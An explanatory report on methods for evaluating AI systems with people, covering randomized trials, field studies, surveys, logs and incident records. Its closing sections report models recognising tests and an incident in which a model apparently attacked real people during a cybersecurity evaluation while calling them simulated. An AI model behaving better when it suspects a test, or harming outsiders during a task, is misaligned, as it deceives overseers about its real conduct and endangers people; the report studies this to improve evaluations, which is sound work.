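Suppose the shop wants to know whether staff make fewer wrong decisions when they see the agent's recommendation. The control group should work as staff would without the agent, including using a search tool if they normally have one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the source of much of the advice here, adds that the two groups' screens should look the same apart from the AI's help, because a better layout could also reduce mistakes.

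Participants should resemble the people who will use the system. Before assigning anyone to a group, the shop should record each employee's experience with refunds and with AI, since both may affect how much the agent helps.

The tasks should resemble the real work, and the shop should also find out how well the agent does them alone. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of simply passing on the AI's answer the AI floor. If people who can't do the human part of a task fall back on copying, then:

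success rate = floor + (1 − floor) × chance of doing the human part correctly

A high floor, meaning that the agent often succeeds alone, makes it hard to see what the person contributes. In Peh and colleagues' model, the information that a task gives about the person is multiplied by 1 − floor ÷ success rate. If the agent alone gets 60% of complaints right and an employee using it gets 80%, the factor is 1 − 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, so the shop would need about four times as many complaints to judge that employee equally well. The shop should keep the easy complaints if they are common in real work, but report the agent's score next to the staff's.

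Next, the shop picks one primary outcome, such as the share of complaints that reviewers judge to have been decided wrongly, without knowing which group handled them. If the shop tested 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, a system with no effect would have a 46% chance of appearing to affect at least one. The shop can still record other outcomes, including harms such as staff losing the ability to judge complaints unaided.

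The outcome also determines the size of the trial. The shop needs about 1,860 complaints in each group to have an 80% chance (the trial's power) of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 6% to 4%.

The shop could randomize either complaints or employees. Randomizing complaints requires less data, because each employee works both with and without the agent and serves as their own comparison. But staff may apply what they learn from the agent's explanations to complaints they handle alone, which would hide part of the benefit. Randomizing employees reduces this problem, although colleagues can still swap tips, but it requires far more data because one person's decisions resemble one another. If each employee handles 100 complaints and the correlation between their results is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05, or about 6. Each group would then need about 11,000 complaints and 110 employees.

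Finally, the shop preregisters the trial by filing a dated plan in a public registry before collecting data. The plan includes the primary outcome, the sample size, the analysis and the rules for excluding people. Researchers may still have to change the plan, but readers can see what changed and when.

### Threats to validity

The guidelines sort the ways a trial can mislead into five kinds. Four come from a standard framework in the social sciences, and the fifth comes from the open-science movement. The examples in this table apply them to the invented shop.

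| Principle | Question | Example of a threat | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome capture what matters? | Reviewers reward the longer explanations that staff write with AI | Judge both groups' decisions by the same criteria |
| Internal validity | Did access to the AI cause the difference? | Control staff use a chatbot on their phones | Monitor AI use in both groups |
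| External validity | To whom does the result apply? | The agent helps new staff but not experienced ones | State the population, tasks and model version |
| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the evidence strong enough? | Too few complaints to detect a plausible effect | Calculate the sample size first, and report a range |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others check the work? | The shop reports only its most flattering analysis | Preregister, and share data and code |

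Strength in one row doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a large, well-run trial with a poor outcome measure will precisely estimate the wrong quantity.

Some of the 33 detailed guidelines are demanding. Under them, new claims about what AI causes need a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, though very large preregistered trials can use a looser threshold. The stricter standard would raise the shop's sample from about 1,860 complaints per group to about 3,150. As the guidelines' authors acknowledge, nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies, so for now they work best as a checklist.

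### Chatbots that know more than their users learn

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered trial at Oxford with 1,298 online participants, selected to match the demographics of British adults. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as a search engine. Participants had to identify the condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance.

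When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, the chatbots identified the condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%, according to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026). People using the same chatbots identified relevant conditions in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the control group and identified the condition less often. People using search engines identified it more than 40% of the time (Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

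Only the comparison between the groups of people is randomized, so only it shows the effect of access to a chatbot. The much larger gap between chatbots tested alone (94.9%) and participants using them (34.5%) helps show where the problem lies. The chatbots tested alone received the whole scenario in a doctor's words, while participants had to work out which details to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the preformulation gap, because in the usual test somebody has already turned the patient's story into a tidy case.

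The researchers examined about 30 conversations in detail. Users often left out important facts, and the chatbots mixed good advice with bad. Two people described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o rightly told the one who reported the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but told the one with a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room. A single pair of conversations can't prove that the wording caused the different advice, since a model can give different answers to the same message.

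The Decoder reports that language models simulating patients got better results than real people did, so replacing the participants with simulated ones would have hidden much of the problem. But the real participants were also acting, following a script about an illness they didn't have. Someone in actual pain might describe their symptoms better, or might panic and describe them worse.

### Developers who felt faster

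A trial can also show that people are wrong about how much AI helps them. The best-known example is a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, though the tools used in the study are now out of date. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When it was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could choose not to use any AI.

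Earlier workplace studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can increase both without getting more done, for instance by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before the coin flip and measuring the time taken.

| | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
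| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers afterward believed it had taken 80. The measured times came from the developers' own records for each task, so their error need not have come from misremembering how long they had worked. To judge the benefit, they also had to estimate how long the same task would have taken without AI, which nobody can observe. Surveys that ask users how much time they save have the same weakness.

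Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.03. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the one in the 2026 guidelines.

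METR (2025) worried that people would read the result as proof that AI tools were useless. The guidelines offer a template that makes this harder by requiring writers to name the population, the comparison and the period. Using it, one could write that for experienced developers working on projects they knew well, permission to use AI tools between February and June 2025 raised completion time by an estimated 19%, compared with a ban on generative AI.

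### Participants who won't work without AI

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI shortened the original developers' tasks by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer. It estimates that AI shortened the new developers' tasks by 4%, with an interval from 15% shorter to 9% longer. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, but considers these data very weak evidence of how much more.

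People no longer wanted to risk being assigned to the control condition. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer submits only the rest, even a perfectly randomized trial will find no benefit, because randomization makes the two groups comparable but doesn't correct for tasks that were never submitted.

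METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Others ran AI agents in the background while they did something else, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken.

METR believes its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* examines how large the understatement might be. It starts from an overall speedup of about 6% and reaches about 20% with assumptions chosen to favour high speedups, though its author does not offer this as a best guess. The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI.

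METR is considering running shorter experiments with higher pay, having researchers set the tasks, and keeping each developer in one condition throughout. Developers can't hold back tasks that researchers set, but those tasks are less like real work. Keeping each developer in one condition makes it harder to recruit people who dislike working without AI and lowers the trial's statistical power.

### Outcomes that stand in for other outcomes

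Women attend breast screening to avoid dying of cancer, but a trial that counted deaths would take many years. Researchers therefore use surrogate outcomes, which are earlier results they expect to track the outcome people care about. A surrogate can improve while the real outcome stays the same.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The trial therefore tested the whole procedure for reading mammograms, including the decision to use fewer human readers.

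| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031, according to epocrates). Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

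The sensitivity figure comes from the other two rows: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) is 80.5%. If AI had found the extra cancers at screening but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.76), or about 78%. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, and finding more of those raises sensitivity without helping anyone. However, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

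Interval cancers are a better surrogate because they are cancers that screening failed to catch in time. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the numbers were small, at about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the other, based on the rates in HealthDay (2026). A rough calculation from those counts gives a 95% range from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. ecancer nevertheless reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

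This was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance, not to prove a reduction. The researchers concluded that the new method was not worse by more than that margin. This result is useful to a health service short of radiologists even if the true difference is zero.

### A trial with too few successes

AI developers and governments worry that chatbots could help untrained people do dangerous biology. Benchmarks can't settle this, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a preregistered trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned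 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

All participants had the same four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups, to keep the effect of training separate from the effect of access. Both groups were also affected by eight weeks of practice in the laboratory, which researchers could have mistaken for a benefit of AI in a simple before-and-after study. A control group doesn't remove every practice effect, though. People in the AI group may get better at using AI over time, so a short trial could understate the benefit to experienced users.

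The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, but 4 of the 76 people in that group later reported occasionally using AI to help them study. Excluding these four people did not change any conclusion.

More widespread use would have diluted the result. Suppose the invented shop's staff consult the agent on 90% of complaints in the AI group, while control staff secretly use a similar chatbot on 30%, and the AI group makes 3 percentage points fewer errors. The shop should report the 3 points first, because that comparison keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. It can then estimate the effect of use itself:

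3 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 5 points

This second figure applies only to complaints where the assignment changed whether staff used AI, and it assumes that the assignment affected errors in no other way. The figure would be wrong if, for example, control staff also became discouraged because they didn't get the agent, and this affected their errors.

Hong and colleagues' primary outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The researchers had planned for completion rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, respectively. With so few successes, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%), so it would miss an effect of that size almost two times in three. Low power also makes positive findings less trustworthy, because a small trial reaches significance mainly when chance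 has exaggerated the effect.

Other results were more favourable to AI. On one of the tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but this comparison is less reliable because access to AI may have influenced who kept attending. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all five tasks estimated that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as something to test in the next trial.

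Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. These changes would have been hard to interpret from a survey of users alone.

### What a null result supports

A null result is one in which the difference is not statistically significant. As with the tests for bias in pain treatment, the range is more informative than that description:

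| Comparison | Estimated change with AI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers in the Swedish trial | 12% fewer | 35% fewer to 18% more |
| Task time for METR's new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |
| Novices completing the core laboratory sequence | 21% fewer | 76% fewer to 162% more |

The first range rules out a large increase in missed cancers. The second makes a slowdown as large as 19% unlikely, at least for the tasks developers were willing to submit. The last is consistent with AI either seriously hindering participants or raising their completion rate to 2.6 times the internet group's.

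To claim that AI makes no important difference, an evaluator needs an equivalence test. As with the gaps between names, the whole range must lie within a limit set in advance. If the invented shop's limit is one percentage point of wrong decisions, a range from 0.5 points fewer to 0.9 points more passes. A range from 2 points fewer to 2.4 points more fails, but this shows only that the trial was too small.

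The burden of proof depends on the decision. A manager who finds no clear benefit can reasonably decline to pay for the agent. A safety assessor can't dismiss the risk just because the laboratory trial found no significant help from AI, since that result doesn't show that the help is too small to matter. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Their participants were novices with a few hours of AI training, and better-trained users or models with specialised tools might achieve more. The trial also left out some difficulties of a real project, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so success in it would not have shown that a novice could manage alone.

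### How trial results age

A trial takes months to run and more to publish, and AI developers release new models in the meantime. The Oxford trial used models that were state of the art in late 2024, but its results appeared in February 2026, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT-5. A participant who wrote about METR's first experiment thought it would be a mistake to still cite its result three months later.

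The available models can also change during a trial. Two new ones came out while Hong and colleagues' participants were in the laboratory, and the researchers added both. The guidelines generally advise keeping to one version so that everyone in the AI group receives the same treatment, which suits a claim about a particular product. Adding the new models was reasonable for a claim about what people could do with the best AI available that summer, but it made it impossible to tell how much each model contributed.

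Some findings probably stay true longer than others. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, told Science News that the chatbots were already so accurate that more medical knowledge would hardly have helped. The problems arose in the conversation. A newer model with better exam scores might therefore do no better with real patients, while one that asked the right questions might do much better. Only another trial with people can show whether a newer model is an improvement.

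Evaluators can sometimes update part of a result without repeating the whole trial. The Swedish researchers used version 1.7 of their software, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so the Swedish procedure would now send more of them to two radiologists. The share of interval cancers with the top score hardly changed, going from 45.0% to 44.5%. Because the comparison used old images, it can't show how radiologists would respond to the new scores.

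After each update, the invented shop could similarly run the new agent alone on the complaints from its trial. Peh and colleagues likewise require a new estimate of the AI floor whenever the model changes. If the agent's recommendations and explanations are nearly the same as before, the old result is still a fair guide. If either differs on many complaints, the shop should repeat the trial with staff. A change in the explanations alone is enough reason to repeat it, because staff may overrule a more persuasive agent less often even when it is no more accurate.

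## Field studies, user surveys and systems that recognise a test

Researchers decide what people do in a trial, but people in ordinary use decide for themselves and do some things the trial's designers wouldn't expect. Customers of the invented shop might have another chatbot write their complaint, give up halfway through, or phone the support desk and get a different answer. To learn about such behaviour, an evaluator needs a field study, which examines a system and its users in the setting where people normally use it.

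Social scientists have used field studies and surveys for decades, but AI evaluators have barely started, according to *Reality Check* (2025). *SPHERE* (2025) reviewed 18 papers from language-technology research and 21 from research on how people use computers. Only two of the 39 deployed a system and studied what users did with it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still described significant gaps in what is known about how people and organisations use AI and what the consequences are.

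### What each method adds

| Method | What the invented shop might learn | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation at work | Support staff retype order numbers because the agent's summary leaves them out | Rare events, and what people do when nobody is watching |
| Interviews | Why a customer with a valid claim gave up | What people forget or won't admit |
| Usage logs | How many customers leave right after a refusal | Why they left, and what they did next |
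| Incident records | How one wrong payment happened, step by step | How often such payments happen |
| User surveys | How many customers think the agent is fair | Mistakes that customers never notice |

These methods work best together. The shop's logs might show that 300 customers left immediately after a refusal last month. Interviews with a dozen of them might reveal that some didn't know they could send a photo of the damage. The researcher can then use the logs to count the refusals in which the agent never asked for a photo.

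### Running a field study

Suppose the shop hires a researcher to find out what happens to customers after the agent refuses a claim. The researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Settle access in writing. The researcher needs permission to watch staff, contact customers and read logs. The agreement should limit what the manager may remove from the findings to things like private details and factual errors. It should also promise staff that the notes won't affect their pay, or they will hide their shortcuts.
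2. Ask for consent. Customers and staff should know what the researcher will record, who will see it and what may appear in print.
3. Sample situations as well as people. The full log of refusals is a better starting point than the complaints file, because it includes customers who left without complaining. The sample should cover busy and quiet weeks.
4. Take dated notes, and keep events apart from interpretations. "Clerk reopened the order at 14:10 and typed in the refund by hand" is an event. "Clerk distrusts the agent" is a guess about the reason.
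5. Interview people about particular cases. "What did you do after the agent refused your claim on Tuesday?" will usually get a more useful answer than "Do you trust the agent?"
6. Code the notes, which means sorting passages into defined categories. Two people should code some of the same notes separately and measure their agreement, as with transcripts. They also need a category for cases they can't decide.
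7. Check the notes against the logs, using order numbers and times. If the log marks a conversation as resolved but the customer says they gave up, the label may only record that the conversation ended. The customer may also have misremembered, so the researcher should read the conversation.
8. Look for cases that don't fit the emerging explanation, and return to the shop if necessary to find some.

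A researcher who deliberately samples more than a small group's share of cases needs to weight the results by group size to estimate the overall error rate. For example, there might be 9,000 refusals about late parcels and 1,000 about damaged goods. The researcher studies 30 of each and finds 3 wrong refusals in the first group and 12 in the second. The unweighted error rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%, which is too high because late parcels are nine times as common. Weighting the groups by size gives 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. That estimate is still rough with so few cases, and the study is mainly useful for explaining how wrong refusals happen.

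### NIST's field tests

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to make testing with ordinary users part of a standard evaluation. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot to which five organisations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal, and planning a trip.

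The pilot tested applications at three levels. In model testing, evaluators submitted a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire. Annotators also labelled the conversations, 508 in all. NIST (2025) combined the labels and the questionnaire answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

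| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing: annotators | Field testing: users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 3.06 | 1.67 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 3.58 | 5.00 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 3.56 | 2.03 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another, because their tasks differed. Within each row, though, the results differ by level. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, which included requests about a nut allergy and coeliac disease. The trip planner looked almost harmless on the fixed prompts but riskier in the tests with people.

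Users and annotators also noticed different things. The television guide's users gave it a risk score of 0 for revealing spoilers and 1.67 for inaccuracy, but 5 for both unhelpfulness and incompleteness. Annotators gave it 3.26 for breaking its rules, which also forbade withholding information that the user was allowed to have. The application may have avoided spoilers by saying too little, which would explain these scores, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Users can easily notice that an answer is unhelpful without knowing that it broke a rule.

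The coding was difficult, too. In 111 of 964 risk annotations, the annotator could not determine whether the application had broken a rule.

ARIA's field testing is only partly a field study. NIST describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", and the instructions asked testers to suppose they wanted to plan a meal. The questionnaire then asked how likely they were to cook it. Someone with a real allergy and a family to feed might read the recipe more carefully than a tester would, or might be in a hurry and not read it at all. Researchers would have to observe people cooking at home to find out.

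NIST has since turned to helping other organisations plan their own evaluations. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) was released in August as a draft for comment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, which Pan and colleagues summarise as stating the objectives, constructing an evaluation for the context, applying the measurements, and questioning the evidence. An organisation assembles its own tests, called events, much as a decathlon combines ten sports. In September, NIST published a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations. *CIRCLE* (2026) is a similar framework with six stages. It includes studies that follow users over time, which matter because staff who check every refund in the first week may check very few by the sixth month. Frameworks like these help a team avoid omissions, but a team that follows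 every stage could still survey the wrong customers.

### 80,508 interviews in a week

Interviews used to be too slow for large samples. In one week of December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Saffron Huang and colleagues report the results in Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026). The 80,508 participants came from 159 countries and used 70 languages. The interviewer asked everyone the same set of questions, with follow-ups based on their answers. Claude then sorted the interviews into categories.

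The most common hope, at 18.8%, was to do better work by handing routine tasks to AI. Personal growth or wellbeing (13.7%) and help with managing daily life (13.5%) came next. In answer to follow-up questions, some people who had begun by talking about productivity explained that they wanted more time with their families. When the interviewer asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they wanted, 81% said yes. The most common worries were unreliability (26.7%), jobs and the economy (22.3%) and loss of human autonomy (21.9%).

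The researchers also separated what people had experienced, or had seen happen to others, from what they only expected:

| Benefit | Seen | Expected | Related harm | Seen | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 30% | 3% | Weaker thinking skills | 8% | 9% |
| Better decisions | 19% | 3% | Unreliable answers | 29% | 8% |
| Emotional support | 13% | 3% | Emotional dependence | 5% | 7% |
| Saving time | 37% | 13% | Time savings that prove illusory | 17% | 1% |
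| Economic opportunity | 19% | 9% | Losing work or income | 4% | 14% |

An evaluator should treat these columns differently, because the 29% who had met unreliable answers were reporting a problem they had experienced, while most people who mentioned losing work were predicting one. The same people often had both hopes and worries. Those who valued AI's emotional support were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it.

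The table gives a total of 37% for unreliability, but the list of worries gives 26.7%. The 26.7% covers only answers to a question about what could go wrong, while the 37% includes anyone who discussed the subject substantively at any point. Both figures come from the same interviews, so anyone comparing two such studies needs to know what each study's figures include.

### People who do not answer

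If Anthropic had drawn its 80,508 participants at random from all its users, the margin of error on the 81% would be about 0.3 percentage points. But the participants chose to take part, and a larger sample would not correct the bias this introduces. Anthropic acknowledges that they were active users who had already found enough value in AI to keep using it. People who had tried Claude and left in frustration were much less likely to answer.

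The interview may also have encouraged people to describe a tension between their hopes and worries, because it asked about hopes first and then about developments that would threaten them. Anthropic replies that such an effect should be about equally strong for every topic, whereas the overlap between a hope and the matching worry ranged from 1.6 to 3.0 times what chance would produce. This is a fair answer about the overlap, but it doesn't address who took part. Participants may also have been kinder about AI because an AI was asking.

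Non-response is a problem even when the invitations go to the right people. Suppose the invented shop emails a survey to 10,000 customers. Of the 800 who reply, 720 say the agent treated them fairly, which is 90%. The true figure for all 10,000 could be anywhere from about 7%, if none of the customers who didn't reply would agree, to about 99%, if all of them would.

The shop can do better by using its logs. Suppose the agent refused 20% of all 10,000 customers but only 5% of those who replied. Of the 760 customers who got a refund and replied, 708 called the agent fair, or 93%. Of the 40 who were refused and replied, 12 did, or 30%. Weighting these figures by the shares of all customers who were refunded and refused gives 0.8 × 93% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 80%. The correction assumes that refused customers who replied resemble those who didn't, and it relies heavily on 40 people. The shop could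 check by phoning a random sample of the customers who ignored the email and paying them for their time.

### Who decides what outsiders may see

Logs cover everyone who used the system, not only those who answer a survey. But they are private, and the company that runs the system controls them. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups studied roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic could review the findings only for accuracy, users' privacy, its own confidential information, and information that would help people break its usage rules. Otherwise the researchers were free to publish their results, even if they embarrassed the company.

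One group, a Stanford laboratory, studied the work people bring to Claude. It found that over half of the conversations involved tasks that affect other people or are hard to undo, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly delegate tasks with little at stake. These higher-stakes tasks came up most often when users wanted professional guidance on matters such as law or money. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted.

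The Stanford study is about work but didn't involve watching people do it. A log usually ends when the user leaves the chat, so it can't show whether a manager checked a contract before signing it. Interviews can fill some of this gap. Anthropic used its AI interviewer to talk to 1,250 professionals, partly to learn what they do with Claude's output. Neither logs nor interviews replace visiting the office, where a researcher might see that a colleague checks everything the manager copies from the chat.

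Privacy protection also made errors harder to find. The outside researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only categories and percentages. A badly worded question could put conversations in the wrong category, and nobody could read the conversations to catch the mistake. The researchers therefore tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. But people in WildChat use AI more casually, and some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on the study's conversations.

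A company could fix this by letting a few outsiders read a small random sample under strict confidentiality, if users have agreed to it. In the AISI investigation discussed below, a few researchers at two organisations could read unredacted records under a similar arrangement. The people in the sample would still lose privacy.

A developer can also stop giving outside evaluators access before release. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. AISI included the model in experiments it published the following month, but by then the model was already in use.

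### Incidents without exposure

Incident records give details that surveys and logs lack. Pan and colleagues mention *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The invented shop should read about this case, because its refund agent could misstate a policy in the same way. But the case does not show how often the chatbot made such mistakes.

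Pan and colleagues therefore use incident reports only to classify causes. They want public registries to also record exposure, such as the number of systems in use, hours of work or tool calls.

The number of incidents found also depends on how hard people look. If the shop doubles its reviewers and finds twice as many wrong payments, the agent may be no worse than before. The shop should record how many conversations the reviewers read and how they chose them. Reviewers can estimate the failure rate from a random sample. Searching for suspicious refunds will find more failures per hour, but the results can't be used in that estimate.

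### When people know that someone is watching

People often behave differently when someone is watching them. Researchers call this reactivity or the Hawthorne effect, after studies of workers at a factory near Chicago in the 1920s and 1930s. In the shop, a clerk with a researcher at the next desk may follow the rules and open every customer's photo before approving a refund.

Logs can show how large the effect is. Suppose clerks opened the photo for 60% of claims before the researcher arrived, 85% in the first week of observation and 63% in the fourth. The first week's notes would then describe clerks being careful, while the fourth week's would be closer to normal practice. Researchers usually address this by staying longer, which is expensive.

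### Models that recognise a test

Language models show something similar. Contreras cites a 2024 study in which Salecha and colleagues found that models answering personality questionnaires shifted their answers towards the socially desirable end when they could infer that they were taking a personality test. Those models are now old, and the finding concerns what models say about themselves, which is a poor guide to what they do.

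Later measurements look at behaviour in longer tests. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. Mythos Preview, from 2026, appeared to be even more aware of tests than Claude Opus 4.6. In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test, according to an Anthropic figure cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

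A figure like 29% is hard to interpret alone, because a model might also suspect a test during ordinary work. Suppose the refund agent's reasoning mentions a test in 30% of the shop's test conversations. The agent can hardly tell test conversations from real ones if it also mentions a test in 28% of the real ones, but it can if that rate is only 1%. An evaluator therefore needs both rates, and even these may miss some cases, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

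When a model recognises a test, the effect on results can be large. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the evaluation. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that nobody came to harm. AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access and placed several models in it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, found that more recent Anthropic models more often showed awareness that they might be in a test of their conduct. Models that showed this awareness generally did not attack.

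Claude Opus 5.5, one of the newer models, never attacked in the rebuilt scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues think part of the improvement may come from the model recognising the test. If so, the absence of attacks overstates how well it would behave in real use, though these results don't show by how much. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it showed so much awareness of the simulation that they could not be confident in the conclusions.

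Models can make the opposite mistake too. Mythos 5 wrongly described the real people it was targeting as simulated, often for reasons that did not support the conclusion. For instance, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, although human programmers also use such files. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model described everything as simulated, since a model can reach the same conclusion when the people are real.

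Asking a model directly does not establish whether it believes the harm is real. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's summary of its own work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. As they added more, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real and was out of bounds, but it kept attacking at the same rate. Six of the seven models compared frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would cause real harm.

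### Three remedies and what they cost

Evaluators can make tests more realistic. UK AISI built software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and found that the software substantially reduced how often models considered that they might be in a test. The institute also checked whether models could distinguish these simulated sessions from real coding sessions by its staff. A realistic test of the refund agent might include order histories with ordinary gaps, customers who change the subject, and a refund system that responds at its usual speed.

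The work of making tests realistic has to continue as models change, because a test that seems real to one model may be obvious to the next. Realism also conflicts with safety. The most realistic test connects an agent to the real world, where outsiders can become targets, as the July incident shows. AISI's follow-up experiments protected outsiders by using a simulator to invent every tool's responses, but invented responses can give a model extra clues that it is being tested.

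The shop can also find out which clues, if any, affect the agent's decisions. It could take 500 test complaints, make one version of each with an obviously artificial customer name and one with a plausible name, and compare the agent's decisions within each pair. This is better than comparing the conversations in which the agent mentioned a test with the others, because the agent may mention a test mainly when a complaint is strange, and strange complaints may be harder or easier to decide.

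Unobtrusive observation avoids artificial clues altogether. Reviewers grade a random sample of real conversations after they end, so the agent handles each one as ordinary work. The shop can do the same with its clerks by telling them that reviewers will check some of their refunds, but not which ones. Secretly filming the clerks would affect their behaviour even less, but few people would consider that acceptable.

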